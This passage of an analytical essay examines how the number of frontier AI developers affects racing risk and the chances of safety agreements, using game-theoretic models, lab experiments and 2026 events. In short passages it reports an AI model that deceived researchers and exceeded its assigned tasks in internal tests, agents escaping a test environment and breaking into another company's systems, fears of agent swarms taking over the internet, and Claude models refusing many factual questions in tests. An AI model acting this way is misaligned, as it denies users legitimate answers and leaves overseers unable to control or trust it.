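| Everyone's capability | 1 | 67% | 75% | 83% |
| Nothing | 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 10 | 1.3% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
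| Everyone's capability | 10 | 10% | 14% | 22% |

Extra teams lower the risk in only one row, where each team knows its own capability and capability matters a lot. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With e at 1, a third team reduces the risk once μ is above about 5. The risk is already below 6 percent at that point, so the exception applies mainly to races that are fairly safe.

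### Why the gap can matter more than the count

If every team knows everyone's capability, the most capable team always wins. Its safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. To win, the second team would have to set its safety Δ below the leader's, which would give it a payoff of s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). The two are equal when

s = Δ/e

so this is the highest safety level the leader can choose without tempting the second team to overtake it.

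Suppose three teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and e is 1. The leader is 0.1 ahead, so the chance of disaster is 90 percent. If the weakest team drops out, the risk stays the same. If the second team drops out instead, the lead grows to 0.6 and the risk falls to 40 percent. Adding ten teams with capabilities of 0.5 to the original three would not change the risk. In this version of the model, a larger field is more dangerous only because it makes a close second more likely.

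By this reasoning, going from three frontier developers to two would improve safety little if the remaining two stayed within a few weeks of each other. Losing a developer that was six months behind would improve it even less.

Profits can have a similar effect without a single winner. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that earn money while advancing a technology that will cause disaster at some unknown point. Each firm keeps going as long as the percentage increase in its profits from further progress is greater than the risk of losing them all. Suppose a month of extra progress raises a firm's odds of winning each customer by about 10 percent. A firm with half the market gains about 5 percent more revenue, so it might accept a 5 percent monthly risk of disaster. A firm with 90 percent of the market gains only 1 percent and would stop much sooner.

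But in this model a second firm doesn't always add risk. If a rival's progress reduces a firm's profits by the same percentage however advanced the firm is, the rival doesn't change how much the firm gains, in percentage terms, from further progress. As long as each firm can immediately see when the other stops, both stop where a monopolist would.

A developer that is close behind can be more dangerous than one that has caught up, particularly if it is in a hostile country. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model two states that can deploy a technology early or wait until they understand it better. If the states are only moderately hostile to each other, or the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state waits unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the lagging state is fairly close, it gambles on an unsafe version, and the shared risk falls if it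 catches up.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) supports part of this. In the experiment, 338 people played in pairs and chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices also earned more right away but increased the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a limit of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

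The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at a limit of 90 percent than at 60, but found no difference. Participants' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. The opponent's previous move mattered more. If it was unsafe, the odds of an unsafe choice in the next round rose by 80 to 90 percent. Players who were behind also chose the unsafe option more often than players who were ahead, though this result was statistically weaker. Both findings came from exploratory analysis, so they need repeating. The experiment always had two players, and each risked only their own payoff, so it can't show how a third rival or a shared danger would affect play.

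### Luck, money and waiting for others

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. In its model of two states, the chance of winning depends on the size of the lead and on how decisive the race is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance of winning if decisiveness is 1 and a 99 percent chance if it is 50. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small reduction in safety is more likely to change who wins.

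Luck also changes the effect of knowing about rivals. States that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety sharply. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that making capabilities public is safer than keeping them private unless the race is very decisive. AI developers know a lot about each other from public tests. A different developer has taken the top score about every three months, so a small lead doesn't seem decisive yet.

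*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same total among more firms shifts resources towards speed and raises the risk of disaster. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect building AGI to leave them worse off on average. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that dropping out wouldn't protect a firm, because a disaster caused by a competitor would ruin it anyway.

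Whether extra resources raise or lower the risk depends on the same threshold. Giving each firm more resources can lower the risk when there are few firms, because some of those resources go to safety, but it raises the risk when there are many. Limits on computing power could therefore increase the risk in an industry with only two or three leaders.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much each extra laboratory might matter during a period when AI automates AI research. In the paper's model, each laboratory chooses how much of its compute to spend on making models more capable. It gets the full benefit of arriving early but takes account of only part of the danger it creates.

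| Laboratories | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan takes the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of competition so that three laboratories spend half their compute on capability research. He also assumes that adding a laboratory doesn't increase the total danger if all laboratories keep the same pace. If each laboratory instead adds its own danger, laboratories may slow down as their number grows, but in all of Gan's cases the total risk still rises as the number grows to five.

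Competition can also make companies delay a release. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that choose between releasing a product now and testing it privately first. A release shows whether the technology is safe, and the two products are likely to share faults. If being first is valuable, both firms may release too early. But if private tests are unreliable, each may wait to learn from the other's release. For a given advantage from being first, firms rush when the product is probably safe, wait for each other when it is riskier, and hold back whether or not they compete when it is very risky.

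### Evidence from airlines and banks

Airlines provide some evidence that financial pressure reduces safety. In a 1990 study of 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986, the economist Nancy Rose found that less profitable airlines had more accidents and incidents, particularly among the smaller ones. Poor management could cause both low profits and accidents, so the link doesn't prove that a lack of money made flying more dangerous.

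The rate of fatal accidents on American airlines kept falling even as competition increased. In 1978 Congress let airlines set their own fares and routes, which brought in new airlines and price wars. The government still regulated safety, and aircraft improved, so deregulation may have slowed the fall in accidents without stopping it.

In banking, concentration and competition have to be measured separately. In a 2006 study, Thorsten Beck, Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Ross Levine compared 69 countries from 1980 to 1997. Countries where a few banks held most of the assets were less likely to have a banking crisis, and so were countries whose rules allowed more competition. The safest combination in their data was therefore a few large banks that still faced the threat of new rivals.

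Protection from competition might make banks more careful, because a bank that expects large future profits has more to lose by failing. Michael Keeley gave this reason in a 1990 study of large American banks. He found that banks with more market power held more capital against losses and paid lower interest on uninsured borrowing, which suggests that lenders thought them safer. A secure lead could make an AI developer more careful for the same reason, but only about disasters that would put it out of business.

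Competition is most harmful when customers want lower standards. In a 2013 study of 28 million vehicle emissions tests in New York State, Victor Bennett and colleagues found that testing stations with more local competitors passed a larger share of cars. Drivers wanted to pass and could go to another station, while the pollution harmed other people.

Only some customers want safer AI models. A company that uses an AI agent wants it to follow instructions and leave unrelated files alone, but someone planning a cyberattack would prefer a model with weaker safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that companies have less reason to prevent harm that falls on outsiders, appears late or is hard to trace. It also warns that developers who delay a release for more testing may lose customers to less cautious competitors.

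### OpenAI's shelved model and Anthropic's dropped pledge

OpenAI cancelled a model release in the middle of a close race. On 28 September 2026, it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). In internal tests, the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks.

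The decision shows that competition doesn't always push a company into releasing a model it considers unsafe. But OpenAI gave up fairly little by cancelling the release. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before, and by mid-November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra. An agent that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold it back. Cancelling a release also doesn't require a developer to stop its research.

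Under its 2023 safety policy, Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. Its stated reason was that if it stopped while others continued, developers with weaker safeguards would set the pace, which could make the world less safe. Time magazine reported that the new policy still provides for a delay if Anthropic's leaders believe both that the company is ahead and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. This fits the theoretical models in which a larger lead makes it easier for a developer to be cautious.

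Gan's calculations support Anthropic's fear of losing the race, but they also suggest that one laboratory stopping alone would reduce the danger. If one of three laboratories almost stops its capability research, the other two cut theirs from 50 percent of compute to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that competitors should slow down if one firm makes a convincing commitment to caution. But in Gan's model, the cautious laboratory's chance of winning the market falls from 33 percent to about 1 percent. Agreements to slow down are meant to spread that sacrifice across laboratories.

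### How rivals can make each other safer

In the basic race model, a team gets nothing back for its precautions until it wins. Suppose instead that customers prefer safer AI, and that the extra revenue makes up for a fraction b of the speed a team loses through precautions. A cut in safety then gains the team only 1 − b times as much speed, and the safety level becomes

s = μ/(en(1 − b))

With three teams and both μ and e at 1, recovering half the lost speed (b = 1/2) halves the risk from 67 to 33 percent, and recovering two-thirds removes it. When b is 1/2, extra rivals still raise the risk, which returns to 67 percent with six teams. However, competition could also raise b, because customers can punish an unsafe supplier only if they can switch to another.

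Business customers may also change how regulation works. In an earlier model with one AI provider and one firm using its technology, weak safety rules backfired. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) includes competition and bargaining among the firms that use AI, and in its model weak rules no longer backfire.

Customers have switched AI suppliers on principle at least once. After OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon in February 2026, many people deleted ChatGPT, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. These customers were objecting to a widely reported contract, which is much easier to judge than a model's hidden behaviour.

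Air travellers had much clearer information but didn't react strongly. Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman studied crashes by American airlines between 1960 and 1985. They found little sign that passengers avoided an airline after it had a crash in the years before deregulation, and only weak signs in the years after. A crash reduced the value of the airline's shares by about 1 percent on average, far less than the crash cost society. AI customers may react more strongly when they can switch models in minutes, but if they behave like air travellers, a developer may not lose many of them after an accident.

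Competitors can also find faults that customers would miss. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy. Each company had the expertise to test the other's models and a commercial reason to look for weaknesses.

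Such tests need only one capable competitor, so a third or fourth developer adds less than the second. Competitors also can't test models that a developer keeps for internal use, and those could be the most dangerous if AI takes over much of the research.

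## Safety agreements among few or many developers

An agreement to slow AI development is usually easier to keep among three companies than among ten. When ten companies share the benefit, each gets less from the agreement and gains more by breaking it. In 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all supported some form of joint limit or testing, but no binding agreement followed.

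### When each developer keeps its word

Suppose N equal developers agree to hold back and share the total gain, G per period, equally. A developer that breaks the agreement takes all of G for one period. The others then stop cooperating for good, and nobody gains anything more. Each developer values a dollar in the next period at δ dollars today.

A developer that keeps its word gets G/N now, δG/N in the next period, δ²G/N in the one after, and so on. The total is

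G / (N(1 − δ))

A developer that cheats gets G once. Keeping the agreement pays at least as well if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/N

A period is the time the other developers need to notice cheating and respond, so the condition also limits how long they can take. The last two columns of the table give the longest delay that still deters cheating when developers value a gain one year away at 80 or 50 percent of the same gain today.

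| Developers | Smallest δ | Longest delay at 80% | Longest delay at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 37 months | 12 months |
| 3 | 0.67 | 22 months | 7 months |
| 5 | 0.80 | 12 months | 4 months |
| 10 | 0.90 | 6 months | 2 months |

A value of 50 percent would be extreme in most industries, but it is plausible for a developer that thinks a rival may permanently win the race within a year or two, since there may be no gains left to share after that.

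### Hidden cheating and the cost of checking

Cheating is harder to deter if the others may miss it. Let q be the chance that they catch a cheat in any period, and suppose a cheat keeps taking the whole gain until then. The condition becomes

δ ≥ (N − 1) / (N − 1 + q)

If q is 50 percent, the smallest δ rises from 0.67 to 0.80 for three developers and from 0.90 to 0.95 for ten.

False alarms also do more damage in large groups. Suppose each developer has a 2 percent chance of being falsely accused in each period, and one false accusation ends the agreement. With three developers, the agreement has a 94 percent chance of surviving each period. With ten, the chance is 82 percent, which is below the 90 percent that ten developers need even if they are perfectly patient. At this error rate, no group of more than seven can sustain the agreement.

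The cost of checking depends on who does it. If each developer sends a team to every other, three developers need six teams and ten need 90. At $50 million a year per team, the figure used earlier for government specialists, the teams would cost $300 million a year for three developers and $4.5 billion for ten. A shared inspector needs only one team per developer, or $500 million a year for ten.

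Outsiders can't replace such inspectors. *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) reports that outside estimates of training compute can be wrong by a factor of 30 and that half of the models have no estimate. Total spending also reveals little about individual training runs, because a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about 1 percent of what Anthropic spent on compute in nine months.

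### How a safety agreement differs from a price cartel

The condition above comes from the theory of price cartels, whose members divide a sum of money. Part of the benefit of a safety agreement is a lower risk of disaster, and developers don't have to divide that. Suppose precautions cost each developer 1 per period, and one developer's precautions are worth 0.6 to every developer, including itself. Nobody would take them alone. If all N developers do, each gains 0.6N − 1, while a cheat gains 0.6(N − 1) for one period. The agreement then holds if

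δ ≥ 0.4 / (0.6(N − 1))

The smallest δ that sustains cooperation is now 0.67 for two developers, 0.33 for three and 0.07 for ten, so larger groups cooperate more easily. This result depends on each extra developer adding a separate danger that its precautions remove. If the total danger is fixed and each developer controls part of it, the smallest δ again rises with the number of developers, from 0.67 for two to 0.75 for three and 0.81 for ten. The first result also assumes that nine developers would abandon their precautions because the tenth cheated, which is hard to believe.

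AI developers would compete for the same customers and face the same danger. I expect competition to affect their decisions more, because they lose customers within weeks but may never know that their caution prevented a disaster.

AI developers who break a safety agreement are also harder to punish than cartel members who break a price agreement. Cartel members can cut their prices the day after a rival does, but AI developers may need months to match a cheat's new model. They can punish the cheat only by racing again, which brings back the danger the agreement was meant to avoid.

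If the law allows a safety agreement, though, it has a large advantage over a cartel because developers can make it openly. They could publish it, let inspectors in and ask governments to punish cheats, whereas cartels have to hide, so they can't sign contracts or hire auditors.

### Laboratory evidence on group size

Economists have tested the effect of group size by paying people to act as competing firms. In *Two Are Few and Four Are Many*, Steffen Huck, Hans-Theo Normann and Jörg Oechssler (2004) set up markets with two, three, four or five firms. Participants chose how much to produce in each of 25 rounds, faced the same rivals throughout and could not talk to them.

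In a market like the one in the experiment, a perfect cartel produces half as much as fully competitive firms would. N firms that each maximise their own profit produce N/(N + 1) of the competitive amount, which is 67 percent with two firms, 75 percent with three and 80 percent with four. Some pairs in the experiment colluded by producing less than 67 percent. Groups of three produced about as much as firms maximising their own profit would. Groups of four or five never colluded, and some produced nearly the fully competitive amount.

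Later work found a more gradual decline. Niklas Horstmann, Jan Krämer and Daniel Schnurr (2018) combined earlier experiments with two of their own, which had 368 participants. Collusion fell when the number of firms rose from two to three, and again when it rose from three to four. This evidence suggests that a fourth frontier developer would make tacit restraint harder, but that there is no sharp limit at three.

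Developers negotiating a safety agreement could talk, however, which makes cooperation much easier. Fonseca and Normann (2012) compared markets of two, four, six and eight firms with and without communication. Groups of every size earned more when they could talk, and medium-sized groups gained the most, since pairs often colluded without talking. Roux and Thöni (2015) let firms punish a particular rival instead of the whole market. This made collusion easier, especially in larger groups.

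Experiments on shared benefits suggest that having many participants is even less of a problem. Mark Isaac, James Walker and Arlington Williams (1994) asked groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100 people to contribute to a common fund that paid everyone. The groups of 40 and 100 cooperated more than the smaller ones.

None of the participants in these experiments risked a company or a disaster, so the results don't show how large a workable AI agreement could be. But they suggest that having inspectors who can identify which developer is cheating would matter more than having one fewer developer.

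### The proposals of 2026

By the summer of 2026, many people inside the leading laboratories wanted a slowdown. In July, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked the American government to help build the tools to make a slowdown possible, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The obstacle, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), was that any laboratory that slowed down alone would fall behind the others.

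That month Demis Hassabis, who then led Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body to test frontier models from across the industry. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) reports that other AI leaders endorsed it. Such a body would check each model against a common standard but wouldn't by itself limit how fast developers could go.

OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development for a while, acting on its own, after its agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved the safety problems well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

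Dario Amodei published the most detailed plan on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he worried that within six to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet. He did not want to stop training. He wanted developers to take enough time to make each model safe, with outside evaluators confirming that they had, and thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The plan has three steps, which need not happen in order:

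1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same access as employees. Anthropic committed to this alone.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Amodei expects that some of this will need government support for legal reasons.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

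According to Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all agreed with the essay within hours, but agreeing required nothing of them. Mowshowitz concludes from a close reading of Anthropic's prospectus that the company will accept evaluators even if no other company does, but will pace its research only if the whole industry does. Anthropic also tells investors in the prospectus that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. A company that believes this has a strong reason to cheat on an agreement to pace research, and just as strong a reason to expect its rivals to cheat.

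On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump called "morally binding". According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, it calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. Amodei called the accord "a start", and it doesn't require anyone to slow down.

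In November Amodei went further and proposed legislation with speed limits that would prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he reports that evaluators have begun work at Anthropic. The political scientist Dave Karpf doubts that they can do much. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he argues that bank supervisors have influence because the government can impose serious penalties, and that Anthropic's evaluators have no such power behind them. In the repeated-game model, evaluators raise the chance of catching a developer that cheats, but someone still has to punish it.

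On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The Next Web reported the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Pachocki suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which is lower for models that predict text better. A model that always assigned the correct next word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of eight.

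Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work together on measurement. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that developers could easily game it, and that limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks without making it much better at predicting text. If Kaplan is right, a developer could defeat the purpose of the agreement while obeying its terms.

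| Proposal | Who takes part | Who is outside |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | Developers that submit models for testing | Any developer that refuses |
| Amodei's evaluators | Anthropic, and others if they choose or governments require it | Everyone else for now |
| Amodei's democratic agreement | Frontier companies in democratic countries | Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and other Chinese developers |
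| Amodei's global agreement | Democratic and authoritarian governments | Governments that decline |
| White House Accord | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Nvidia | Amazon, Microsoft, Chinese developers |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | Laboratories that agree to them | Laboratories that do not |

### How long outsiders allow a slowdown to last

An agreement among American developers has a time limit if Chinese developers continue at full speed. Let L be the outsiders' lag, and let the leaders slow to a fraction v of their earlier pace. The outsiders catch up after

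L / (1 − v)

With a lag of three months, outsiders catch up after three months if the leaders stop completely, six if they halve their pace and 12 if they slow by a quarter. With a lag of seven months, the upper estimate for cybersecurity, the figures are seven, 14 and 28 months. Amodei's extra year or two is therefore possible only with a mild slowdown or a long lag, unless Chinese developers slow down too.

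The trailing developers would probably slow down somewhat, because they learn from the leaders' published models. The formula therefore gives the shortest time the leaders would have. Amodei also wants to keep American export controls on chips, which would lengthen the lag. But the controls make a global agreement harder for Beijing to accept, since a Chinese developer would be promising not to catch up while the United States limited its access to chips. The two governments have at least set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

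### Whether antitrust law forbids an agreement

American law bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A joint decision to release better products more slowly could easily count as one. In September a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally coordinating a slowdown at the expense of paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

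Good intentions are a weak defence against an antitrust charge. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court held that a defendant can't justify an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful. AI developers who defended an agreement by arguing that racing is dangerous would face the same problem.

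Companies have also cooperated to delay safer technology. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the large American car makers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls. The companies settled without a trial.

The companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson had already said, as a personal opinion, that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek an exemption while lobbying for regulation (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

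Many lawyers think developers can coordinate on safety to a large extent without an antitrust exemption. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that existing law offers several routes to coordination, with different degrees of protection. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse and argues that safety talks can go ahead without one. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance from the authorities. One suggestion was a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. Such a letter wouldn't stop private lawsuits like the one in September.

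Sharing test methods or hiring evaluators is fairly safe legally. Each developer may also slow down on its own, and the companies may lobby together for a law that slows them all. A private agreement on the pace of progress matters most and is the difficult case. It looks more suspicious as more of the leading developers take part. American guidelines offered some protection to joint research that left at least three independent competitors outside it, until the authorities withdrew them in December 2024. An agreement among all three frontier developers would leave no outside competitor within three months of the best model.

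Congress could solve the problem by setting the limits itself, because companies that obey a law aren't making an agreement. It did something similar with cigarette advertising. In 1969 the American cigarette companies offered to stop advertising on television and radio if they received an antitrust exemption. Congress banned the advertisements instead, starting in January 1971.

### Whether a freeze protects incumbents

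The cigarette advertising ban also supports the critics of a slowdown. The companies saved money on advertising, and new brands lost the best way to reach smokers. In a 1991 study, the economist Woodrow Eckard found signs of weaker competition after the ban, including higher profit margins.

Allyn reported the same concern about AI in September. A limit on research could save the leaders billions of dollars a year while making it harder for others to overtake them. Amodei gives the critics some support by promising developers time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

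One reply is that, unlike a cap on everyone's rate of progress, a cap on how capable models can be holds back only developers that have reached it. Inspection costs fall more heavily on small companies. A $50 million team is a minor expense for a frontier developer but equals nearly 3 percent of what Reflection AI pays each year for computing power. Exempting developers well below the frontier would remove most of that burden.

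The critics are also right that Anthropic would benefit from a freeze while it is ahead. But the plan could still reduce the danger, and the employees who signed the July petition came from companies in quite different positions.

### How an agreement could change the number of survivors

If customers spend $200 billion a year and research costs each developer $25 billion, the free-entry formula gives 2.8 frontier developers. If an agreement halved the cost of research without reducing revenue, the formula would give four. If followers then caught up and took half of the revenue, the number would fall back to 2.8. The number would also stay near 2.8 if the developers spent their savings on safety research, as Amodei hopes, because each would still have to pay for that research.

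An agreement that effectively limited automated research could have a larger effect. Such research is the most likely way for one company to get far ahead of the others, so limiting it would make a monopoly less likely.

But a successful slowdown would become harder to maintain as other developers caught up. If the leaders stopped completely, most of the seven to nine developers within about six months of the frontier could reach it within half a year. An agreement among that many needs a δ of 0.86 to 0.89, instead of 0.67 for three, and some of the new members would be Chinese. The original three would therefore have to bring the followers in while they still had a lead to bargain with.
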